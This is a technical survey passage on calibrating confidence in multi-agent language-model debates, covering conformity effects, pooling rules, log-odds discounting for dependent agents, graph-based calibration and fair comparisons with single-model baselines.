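The numbers measure a debater's expectation of winning after it had just argued an assigned side as well as it could. Judging whether its own answer is correct is a different task. The prompts also described the number as a bet in dollars, which is not quite a probability, although the average opening bet of 50.0 in the last setting suggests that the models treated it as one.

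### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied debates about questions with known answers. Their panels had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into grade-school maths problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects (MMLU-Hard). Each agent answered, stated a confidence from 0 to 100 and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it saw one of three things:

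- In debate, it saw its own previous answer and the answers, confidences and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In a control condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

After debating GSM-Hard problems, the Ministral agents had an average confidence of 98.1 and an accuracy of 14.4%. After self-correction, their confidence was almost the same (97.9), but their accuracy was 37.3%, so debate widened the gap by lowering accuracy. Confidence had little room to rise, because 78.5% to 95.6% of the agents' stated confidences, depending on the model, were exactly 100 before any discussion. Average overconfidence was higher after debate than after self-correction in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and lower in the other three.

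Debate had a more consistent effect on two other quantities, the confidence gap and the excess vote share. The confidence gap is the average stated confidence in right answers minus the average in wrong answers. The excess vote share is the average share of agents that gave the most common answer minus the accuracy of that answer. The table gives both in percentage points, with the excess vote share calculated from the paper's figures for agreement and accuracy.

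| Benchmark and model | Gap, debate | Gap, self-correction | Gap, unrelated text | Excess, debate | Excess, self-correction | Excess, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 24.7 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 21.6 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 29.4 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
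| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 |

The confidence gap was narrower after debate than after self-correction in every row. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which they argue raises confidence whether or not an answer is right. But unrelated text narrowed the gap about as much, so a longer prompt alone may cause the effect.

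The excess vote share is better evidence of peer influence because it was highest after debate in every row. Reading peers' answers to the same question increased the agents' agreement more than their accuracy. On these panels, vote shares after debate overstated accuracy by 21 to 35 points.

All three models are small, and every row except the first is based on only 100 questions. The agents had no roles and no search tool, so the results don't apply directly to Collaborative Calibration.

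### Confidence before and after a second round

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies, prompted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged whether a text supported a claim and stated their confidence. They then read one another's arguments and judged again. Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran each example in all six speaking orders.

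Confidence in the second round had a correlation of +0.69 with confidence in the first round and only +0.10 with correctness. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the problem, since even perfect calibration would not produce a correlation near 1 with a right-or-wrong outcome. For perfectly calibrated confidence $c$ and outcome $y$, the correlation equals the ratio of their standard deviations:

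$$\text{corr}(c, y) = \frac{\text{sd}(c)}{\text{sd}(y)}.$$

If accuracy is 75% and confidence has a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation is 0.10/0.43, or about 0.23.

The confidence was also poor by other measures. Verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only about 58%. The AUROC rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, so discussion may have slightly improved how well confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna found narrower gaps, but they compared debate with self-correction, whereas Ji had no condition in which the same agents revised their verdicts alone.

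### Conformity, repeated evidence and shared training

Discussion can mislead partly because agents adopt an answer just because most of their peers gave it. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each Qwen agent could read on MMLU-Hard. With two, four and nine peers, the most common answer's final share of the vote was 81.6%, 85.4% and 90.1%, but accuracy stayed at about 60%. They also report that agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. This figure overstates conformity, because the most common answer's average share was already 87.2% before the agents saw one another's work.

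*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures this more cleanly. Each model had seven peers, and the experimenters varied how many were allies, meaning peers who did not back the wrong answer. The table shows how often models conformed to the wrong answer.

| Model size | No allies | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
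| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Small and medium models seem to respond to how many agents support each answer, since a single dissenter made no difference and conformity dropped sharply only as allies approached a majority. Large models conformed less from the start, and the first ally reduced their conformity further.

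Larger models may have the opposite problem of hardly changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8 27B and another open-weight model, Inkling, debate 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. When a prompt asked for a friendly tone, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when it asked for a hostile one. Yet 92% to 97% of final answers matched the agent's initial answer. In the two open-weight models, the probability of the chosen option stayed close to 1 even after a peer argued against it.

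Qian's results show that a reply such as "I strongly agree" can reflect the requested tone more than any change of position, so a system that used such replies to estimate confidence would partly be measuring the effect of its own prompts. The results cannot show whether the agents should have changed their minds, because opinion questions have no correct answer.

Repeated evidence is another problem. If three agents cite the same passage, a fourth may treat it as three pieces of evidence instead of one. Ji measured the embedding distance between each second-round argument and the first-round arguments. The median was only 0.068, so a typical second-round argument repeated what the panel had already written. Formulas for combining confidences can discount this repetition, but an agent reading a transcript has to do so by itself. Repetition can still be useful. On one dataset, accuracy was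 83.6% when agents could read the earlier discussion and 78.8% when they could not.

Shared training limits what discussion can correct. If every copy of a model has learned the same falsehood, none will object to it. Ji rewrote the three role prompts in several ways and tested them on 120 examples, and 49 remained wrong under every version. The advocate and the domain expert had different instructions but the same knowledge, and they were especially likely to err on the same examples.

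### When discussion can help

The failures described above mostly involve similar agents with uninformative confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that debate can work when these two conditions change. They start from a mathematical model by Choi and colleagues, in which each agent's belief works like a tally. An agent with a tally of $S$ votes, a share $p$ of them for the right answer, gives that answer with probability $p$. It then reads the panel's answers and adds them to its tally:

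$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{Sp + R}{S + R + W},$$

where $R$ is the total weight of the right answers it reads and $W$ that of the wrong ones.

Suppose the tally is 10 votes, 7 of them for the correct answer, so $p = 0.7$. If seven of ten agents then answer correctly and every answer has a weight of 1, the new value is (7 + 7)/20 = 0.7. Choi and colleagues proved that the expected value of $p$ never changes in this model, so $p$ is a martingale. Individual debates can move $p$ towards the right or the wrong answer, but these changes average to zero.

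If agents weight each answer by its stated confidence, and that confidence is 80% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, then $R = 5.6$, $W = 1.5$ and the new value is 12.6/17.1, or 74%. If every agent states 98%, the value stays at 70%. If agents state 94% for right answers and 85% for wrong ones, close to the widest gap Bertalanič and Fortuna measured, it rises only to 71%. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected value rises if confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

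That condition must hold among the answers agents give to a single question, which is stricter than requiring it across questions. Suppose every agent says 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and is right 90% and 50% of the time. The agents are perfectly calibrated, and their confidence discriminates well across questions. But on any one question, right and wrong answers get the same weight, so debate still gains nothing. The model also treats debate as counting, so it omits an agent's ability to recognise a sound argument, which the case for discussion depends on.

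### Diverse starting answers and trained confidence

Zhu and colleagues' method changes both the answers that start a debate and the confidence agents express in it. It samples ten answers and picks five with as many distinct answers as possible. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the chance of at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. That gain is surprisingly large, because the average number of distinct answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, so about three quarters of the added answers would have to be correct to produce it.

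Choosing diverse starting answers also changes what a vote share means. If eight of ten sampled answers are A, one is B and one is C, the chosen five are A, A, A, B and C. The starting vote share for A is then 60%, although the model gave that answer in 80% of the samples. Any function that turns vote shares into probabilities would need refitting.

The training has two parts. First, the model learns to state a confidence from 0 to 10. It starts by imitating confidences derived from agreement among its own samples, and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

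$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $w$ is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a proper scoring rule. The training used hard questions, because on easy ones the model was nearly always right with a confidence of 10 and had little to learn from.

Second, the model is trained to revise its answer after reading other agents' answers and confidences, with rewards for both correctness and calibration. At first, agents stopped discussing and just output an answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". This reward encourages signs of engagement but cannot ensure that an agent weighs its peers' arguments.

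On hard questions, the first part of the training lowered the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.257 to 0.167 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. For Qwen, the ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.153 and the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Agreement among repeated samples still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for both models. The reported Brier scores are less reliable. Qwen's is 0.046, but its reported accuracy (57.8%) and AUROC imply a score of at least about 0.06.

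The next table gives accuracy averaged over six benchmarks, four of which also supplied training questions. "Trained for correctness only" means that the model was trained to revise answers with no reward for confidence.

| Panel of five | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate, diverse start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
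| Debate, diverse start, trained for correctness only | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate, trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate, diverse start and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both changes turned debate from worse than a vote into slightly better than one. With a diverse start, rewarding confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama over training for correctness alone. These modest gains support the claim that informative confidence helps. The calibration figures are for single agents, so they don't show that a panel's final confidence is calibrated.

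Post-hoc scaling is a less compute-intensive way to improve the confidences that agents share. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tested several such methods and found that Platt scaling consistently lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in the final round of debate.

An agent's role may also affect how informative its confidence is. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) paired a Constructor with an Auditor on a task of scoring work against a rubric. Token-level confidence detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor but 0.634 for the Auditor. A single calibration function for both roles could therefore give the Auditor too much weight.

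### Debates about images

In *Refine and Align*, Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues adapted Collaborative Calibration to multiple-choice questions about images. Four small vision-language models, including Gemma 3 4B, answer with different prompts. Copies of one of them, Phi-4-multimodal, then defend, criticise and revise the stances. The system derives confidence from token probabilities and averages it over the agents that support the winning answer.

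The researchers also fine-tuned the specialists for calibration, using a loss called AlignCal together with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. The table shows the ECE on ScienceQA and on the yes-or-no questions in VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans.

| System | VQA-RAD | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 0.375 | 0.396 |
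| Gemma alone, tuned with both losses | 0.137 | 0.058 |
| Debate, untuned agents | 0.146 | 0.270 |
| Debate, agents tuned with focal loss only | 0.073 | 0.180 |
| Debate, agents tuned with both losses | 0.098 | 0.055 |

On VQA-RAD, debate between untuned agents had a much lower ECE than Gemma alone, but Gemma was the worst calibrated of the four models. Phi-4-multimodal alone had an ECE of 0.134, slightly better than the debate. On ScienceQA, nearly all the improvement came from tuning, and adding debate lowered tuned Gemma's ECE only from 0.058 to 0.055. Debate helped more on VQA-RAD. Focal loss alone also gave a better result on that dataset than both losses together.

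This may be because AlignCal does not reward honest confidence. If $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and $p_{\max}$ the probability it gives to its preferred answer, the loss is

$$p_y(1-p_{\max}) + (1-p_y)\,p_{\max}.$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average AlignCal loss is 0.47 if it gives every answer 70% confidence and 0.30 if it gives every answer 100%. AlignCal therefore rewards overconfidence here, and any pressure towards lower confidence has to come from the focal loss.

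## Combining confidences from agents that are not independent

Collaborative Calibration and its adaptation to images both end by averaging the agents' confidences. Averaging is one form of opinion pooling, the statistical term for combining several probabilities of the same claim into one. The main alternative is to add the log-odds. If two agents give a claim the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the two rules are

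$$p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right),$$

where $w$ is a weight. In the table, the claim is that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, so the agents in the last column disagree.

| Rule | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Log-odds, w = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
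| Log-odds, w = 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Log-odds, w = 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the two numbers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a claim about Cambridge might have a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If it is equally likely to refer to either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

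Agents on a panel usually describe the same case, so their evidence may not be independent. Adding their log-odds with weight $w = 1$ is correct if the agents are calibrated, their evidence is independent and the base rate is 50%. If two agents repeat the same evidence, the correct weight is 0.5. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions with two agents cannot be used to tell which rule is right, because all the rules favour the same answer.

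### Why averaging calibrated forecasts gives too little confidence

Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Their average is 90%, but someone who had seen both results should usually be more confident. If half of such patients are healthy and the two results are independent evidence, the combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If instead 90% of such patients are healthy, neither result has added any information, and 90% is the right answer.

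The same thing happens whenever calibrated forecasts differ. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of them is uncalibrated. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let $Y$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not, let $X_i$ be the agents' calibrated probabilities and let $M$ be their average. Calibration implies that $\mathbb{E}[YX_i] = \mathbb{E}[X_i^2]$, so $\mathbb{E}[YM]$ equals the average of the $\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]$. If $M$ were calibrated too, $\mathbb{E}[YM]$ would equal $\mathbb{E}[M^2]$. But an average of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance $D$ of the forecasts around $M$, and therefore

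$$\mathbb{E}[YM] - \mathbb{E}[M^2] = \mathbb{E}[D],$$

which is positive unless the agents always agree. Claims with a high average come true more often than the average implies, and claims with a low average less often.

Suppose two agents each get yes-or-no questions right 80% of the time, independently, and always state 80% confidence. When they agree, which happens on 68% of questions, their average confidence is 80%, but their answer is right 94% of the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that this underconfidence, measured over all questions as the gap between the Brier score the averaged probabilities imply and the actual score, is twice the expected disagreement, $\mathbb{E}[D]$. Here the implied score is 0.189 and the actual score is 0.131, so the gap is 0.058, twice the $\mathbb{E}[D]$ of 0.029.

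Satopää's explanation is that an average gives the right weight to information every forecaster has and too little to information only one of them has. Averaging works well when nearly all information is shared, as at a country fair in 1906 where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. Copies of one language model are more like that crowd than like the two doctors.

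Forecasters often correct an average by extremizing it, or making it more confident. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that the correction should move the average away from the base rate, which need not be 50%. If it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should move up, even though it is below 50%.

### How averaging can hide overconfidence

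Averaging lowers confidence, so it can cancel out overconfidence. Suppose one agent always states 95% and is right 70% of the time, while a second agent gives every answer 50%, regardless of whether it is correct. The average is 72.5%, so the ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.025. The second agent adds no information about which answers are correct, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. If a designer later recalibrates the first agent to 70%, the average drops to 60% and the system becomes underconfident.

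*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the forecasting literature, describes evidence that averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts. It also warns that the average may stay overconfident if the forecasters are too alike. For example, if copies of one model all state 95%, their average is still 95%.

### The cost of assuming independence

Adding log-odds carries the opposite risk, overconfidence. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models by estimating each one's reliability from its agreement with the others, without labelled questions. They then calculated the probability of each answer as if the models erred independently. Average confidence was 99.1% and accuracy 76.9%, for an ECE of 0.223. The calculation also treated eight samples from each model as separate evidence, so up to 72 responses to one question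 counted as independent.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such dependence, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. If $n$ estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For equally reliable agents whose evidence contains normally distributed noise with this correlation, the correct weight on the summed log-odds is $w = 1/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.54$, two agents are worth 1.3 independent ones and $w$ is 0.65. Ten agents are worth only 1.7 and need a weight of 0.17, so a weight that suits a pair would leave a larger panel badly overconfident.

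### Confidence-gated fusion

Elahi and colleagues estimate such a weight from labelled questions. Their method, confidence-gated fusion, combines the four answers and confidences from their two-agent debate:

1. Post-hoc calibration corrects each confidence.
2. A gate keeps an agent's post-debate answer only if the log-odds of its confidence rose by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the first answer stands.
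3. If the two surviving answers agree, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.
4. The system multiplies the result by a discount $w$ and converts it back to a probability.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.3. Agent 1 answers no with 60% confidence, then reads a good argument and answers yes with 80%. The log-odds of its confidence rise from 0.41 to 1.39, so the gate keeps the new answer. Agent 2 answers yes with 70% confidence, then with 72%. Its log-odds rise by only 0.10, so the gate keeps its first answer. Both retained answers are yes, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, which combine to 0.90 if the agents are independent and 0.81 with $w = 0.65$. If the answers had disagreed at the same confidences, the more confident one would have received 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

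In a variant, when one agent starts out much more confident than the other, only that agent presents its reasoning. A separate method, weighted stream voting, gives each of the four answers its own learned weight and adds up the weighted log-odds for each candidate, without a gate.

Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open-weight models on five benchmarks, once with token probabilities and once with stated confidence. The fitted $w$ had a median of 0.65 and was below 1 in 118 of the 120 settings, which include those for the variant. The table gives the ECE of the main method with and without the discount. The task in VAST and EZStance is to judge whether a text supports a position, opposes it or is neutral, and the task in HatEval is to detect hate speech.

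| Benchmark | Token probabilities, w = 1 | Token probabilities, fitted w | Stated confidence, w = 1 | Stated confidence, fitted w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| VAST | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.135 | 0.071 |
| EZStance | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| HatEval | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 0.154 | 0.092 | 0.170 | 0.103 |
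| Average | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.063 |

Like other monotone corrections, the discount barely changed the ranking of answers. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve changed by at most 0.0015.

### What the discount corrects

Elahi and colleagues interpret $w$ as a correction for evidence that the agents share, and note that applying it is equivalent to temperature scaling with $T = 1/w$. When they fitted a temperature to the undiscounted scores based on token probabilities, the average ECE was again 0.055. The discount is therefore ordinary post-hoc calibration of a score that combines two agents.

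A fitted weight below 1 also doesn't prove that the agents are dependent. Tammet and colleagues show that if each agent exaggerates its log-odds by a factor of $k$, the correct weight is $1/k$ even when the evidence is independent. The gate could cause some of this exaggeration, since it favours the higher of an agent's two confidences, and the higher of two uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Dependence is still a likely cause, because language models often share errors, but $w$ does not measure it directly.

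The formula has another problem on questions with more than two options, because it assumes a base rate of 50%. Suppose two agents each give option B on a four-option question a probability of 40%. Both have found evidence for B, since its base rate is 25%. If their evidence is independent and errors fall evenly on the other options, the combined probability should be 57%. Adding the log-odds gives 31%, which is lower than either agent's own estimate. Tammet and colleagues give the general correction, which multiplies the combined odds by $(1-\pi)/\pi$ for a base rate of $\pi$. No positive $w$ can replace this correction here, because shrinking the log-odds moves 31% toward 50% but never above it. This may be one reason the ECE was highest on MMLU, where the models were right only about 43% to 63% of the time. MMLU also had the fewest labelled questions for fitting (195).

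The method's ablation raises doubts about how much the debate helps. With token probabilities, adding the log-odds of the answers given before the debate worked almost as well as the full method. The median difference in the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.08 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With stated confidence, the difference was 0.45 points, which was significant. Removing the fusion and keeping the gate lowered the area much more, by 4.11 and 2.07 points respectively. Elahi and colleagues write that neither part is nearly as effective alone, but these figures support this only for the gate. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining two agents' confidences, which doesn't require a debate.

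### When vote share is too low and when it is too high

Applying a single discount to every question ignores the fact that two agents may share a mistake on one question and err independently on the next. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang and colleagues propose CAGE-CAL, which estimates the agents' dependence separately for each question.

Their panels have up to 20 agents, made by giving four models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4) five different prompts each. The agents either answer independently or communicate in one of four patterns. In a debate, each agent reads the others' first answers. In a chain, each agent reads all earlier answers. In a hub-and-spoke panel, one agent reads the others' independent answers. In a tree, each agent above the bottom layer reads the answers of two agents below it.

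Huang and colleagues describe two ways in which vote share fails. It can be too low when wrong answers scatter. If eight of 20 agents give one answer and the other 12 spread over ten different answers, the vote share is only 40%, but no other answer has more than three votes, so the leading answer may well be right. Independent panels showed this pattern on GSM8K. Vote share becomes too high when communication leads agents to the same wrong answer, as happened with chains on TruthfulQA.

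Communication can also improve calibration. Averaged over five benchmarks, vote share had an ECE of 0.146 for debates, compared with 0.180 for independent panels and 0.195 for chains. If an independent panel's vote share is lower than its accuracy, the agreement added by communication can bring the two closer.

To measure the influence of communication, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's answer with the one it gave alone. In chains on TruthfulQA, 31.7% of agents that had been right alone became wrong. In hub-and-spoke panels, where all agents except the hub still answer alone, the figure was 23.1%. Most of the changes in chains therefore probably come from random sampling, with communication explaining only about nine percentage points.

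### Two graphs of the same panel

CAGE-CAL represents a panel as a graph in which each agent is a point. It builds one graph from the run with communication and another from a run in which the same agents answered the same question alone. Each graph contains three kinds of information:

- **Agents.** Each has 23 numbers, including its confidence from token probabilities, whether it supports the most common answer, how strongly its correctness correlates with that of other agents, and a 16-number embedding of its answer.
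- **Pairs.** A link records whether one agent could read the other's answer, and how often the two were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar labelled questions.
- **Groups.** Further links join all agents that share a model family, a prompt, an answer or a place in the communication pattern.

A graph neural network of the kind Kallem used condenses the two graphs into lists of numbers $h^T$ (with communication) and $h^0$ (without). A second network receives

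$$[\,h^T,\; h^0,\; h^T - h^0,\; b\,],$$

where $b$ indicates which benchmark the question comes from, and outputs the probability that the panel's most common answer is right. The intended use of the difference $h^T - h^0$ is to show how far agreement came from communication, so that the network can lower its confidence accordingly. The training loss combines cross-entropy with a Brier penalty. The final system averages ten trained networks and then applies post-hoc calibration to each benchmark separately.

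The second graph requires an extra run of the whole panel. For panels that never communicate, both graphs come from the same run and the difference should be zero. The method must then use its other inputs, such as the groups of agents that gave the same answer, to correct for scattered wrong answers.

### Which parts of CAGE-CAL help

In the first row of the ablation, an ensemble of decision trees turns a few summary statistics of each panel into a probability. Each later row uses graphs and adds one part to the row above.

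| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics only | 0.080 | 0.748 |
| Graph of the panel as it ran | 0.070 | 0.813 |
| With the no-communication graph | 0.068 | 0.819 |
| With group links | 0.068 | 0.826 |
| With the calibration-aware loss (full method) | 0.056 | 0.836 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, by far the largest gain in AUROC, 0.065, came from replacing the summary statistics with the graph of the panel as it ran. Adding the no-communication graph, the method's central idea, raised the AUROC by only 0.006 and lowered the ECE by 0.002, both less than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the reduction in ECE after the first graph was added came from the loss function, which has nothing to do with communication. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that the gains come from modelling the shift between the two graphs.

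### Does CAGE-CAL learn which questions are hard?

Besides the relations between agents, that first graph contains information about the type and difficulty of the question. The answer embeddings can indicate the type, since "valid", "(B)" and "1941" belong to different tasks. The correlations from nearby labelled questions carry information about difficulty. CAGE-CAL sets a correlation to zero when an agent was right, or wrong, on nearly all of those questions, so a cluster of zeros suggests that similar questions are very easy or very hard. From these inputs, the network could learn which types of question panels do well or badly on without learning anything about dependence.

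Knowing the question type can help a great deal in predicting whether a panel is right. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common types of question, and a panel is right on 95% of one and 45% of the other. A score based only on the type would have an AUROC of 0.80. Neither vote share nor DiscoUQ takes the question type as a direct input.

The results fit this explanation. CAGE-CAL's lead over DiscoUQ in AUROC was largest on BIG-Bench Hard (0.905 against 0.659), which mixes 23 kinds of task, and smallest on GSM8K (0.840 against 0.832), which has only one kind of question. The pattern isn't conclusive, because shared errors could also differ between tasks. The ablation doesn't include a version without the answer embeddings, the statistics from nearby questions or the benchmark indicator.

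Information about a question's difficulty is legitimate evidence for a probability, and a deployed system with suitable labelled questions should use it. But this does not require a panel, because the same questions could inform a single model's confidence. It may also help little on unfamiliar kinds of question. Huang and colleagues tested CAGE-CAL on communication patterns it had not seen in training, and its AUROC (0.822) and ECE (0.066) were nearly as good as before, but the test used the same five benchmarks, with similar labelled questions available. Holding out a whole benchmark, as Jiang did with DiscoUQ, would be a harder test. A simpler test would be to add the panel's accuracy on the 20 nearest labelled questions to a regression on vote share and see how much of CAGE-CAL's lead remains.

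## Multi-agent methods compared with single-model baselines

A panel can look better calibrated than a single model just because it had more labelled questions, more computation or a stronger underlying model. To show that combining agents itself improves calibration, a comparison must hold all three equal and account for any differences between the two systems' answers.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

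Labelled data has a large effect on ECE. If a designer fits a panel's confidence on labelled questions, they should also calibrate the single model's confidence post hoc on the same questions. Jiang compared fitted DiscoUQ scores with unfitted vote shares, and Kallem compared a fitted consensus with the raw confidences of individual models. Neither comparison separates the effect of the panel from the effect of fitting.

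The number of model calls matters because a larger sample of answers is more informative, whether the answers come from one model or several. In Jiang's tests on StrategyQA, the AUROC rose from 0.569 with three agents to 0.637 with five. The paper lists both figures under DiscoUQ, but 0.637 is also its result for vote share alone. A five-agent panel should therefore be compared with at least five samples from one model. It is better to match the number of tokens than the number of calls, because an agent that reads a transcript processes a much longer prompt.

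The single-model baseline should also use the same model as the agents or, if the agents use different models, the best of those models. Otherwise the group may do better only because it includes a stronger model.

AUROC is hard to compare between systems that give different answers. Suppose a panel answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 90% confidence. A single model answers 60 correctly. It has 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. The single model has the higher AUROC (0.81 against 0.50), but the panel has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.15). The panel can also answer all 100 questions at 90% accuracy, while the single model can answer only 50. When the answers differ, the Brier score and the coverage at a fixed accuracy are more reliable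 for comparison than AUROC.

### Collaborative Calibration and six samples of GPT-3.5

Yang and colleagues compared their deliberating panel with a baseline that combines six samples of GPT-3.5 with the model's stated confidence.

| Task | ECE, six samples | ECE, panel | Brier, six samples | Brier, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| TriviaQA | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
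| SciQ (science questions) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Date understanding | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

The panel had a lower ECE on five of the six tasks but a worse Brier score on four, although the difference on business ethics is negligible. On SciQ and AmbigQA, the panel was better calibrated, but its Brier score was about 0.03 worse. The most likely reason is that the panel was less accurate on those two tasks or that its confidence separated right from wrong answers less well.

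The large gain on GSM8K is due more to the poor baseline than to the panel. The baseline had an ECE of 0.657, and an overconfident model with that ECE can be right at most 34% of the time. Another single-model method, which averages stated confidence over repeated samples, had an ECE of 0.093 on the same task, close to the panel's 0.086. On business ethics, one prompt that asks GPT-3.5 for four guesses with probabilities had an ECE of 0.124 and a Brier score of 0.163, both better than the panel's.

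The methods in this comparison differed in labelled data, computation and underlying models. The panel used labelled questions to choose its specialists, which included Mistral 7B and a Cohere model as well as GPT-3.5. The specialists could also run programs and search for facts. Each agent made several calls to argue, rate other arguments, vote again and restate its confidence. The gain on date understanding, for example, could come from writing programs, which a single model can also do.

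### Fusion and debate with the same scaling

Elahi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same kind of temperature scaling, fitted on the same labelled questions, to the best single agent, plain debate and confidence-gated fusion. The next table shows their results with token probabilities, averaged over six pairs of models per dataset. The ranking columns give the change in the area under the accuracy-coverage curve relative to the single agent, in percentage points. The accuracy columns give the change in weighted F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms in each answer class.

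| Dataset | Ranking, debate | Ranking, fusion | Brier, single | Brier, debate | Brier, fusion | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −1.6 | +11.0 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.132 | −4.8 | −0.1 |
| VAST | −0.9 | +6.3 | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.203 | −6.0 | +0.4 |
| EZStance | −5.3 | +4.6 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.227 | −8.2 | −0.3 |
| HatEval | +0.9 | +6.3 | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.237 | −3.3 | +1.6 |
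| MMLU | +7.6 | +9.4 | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.232 | +4.4 | +1.9 |

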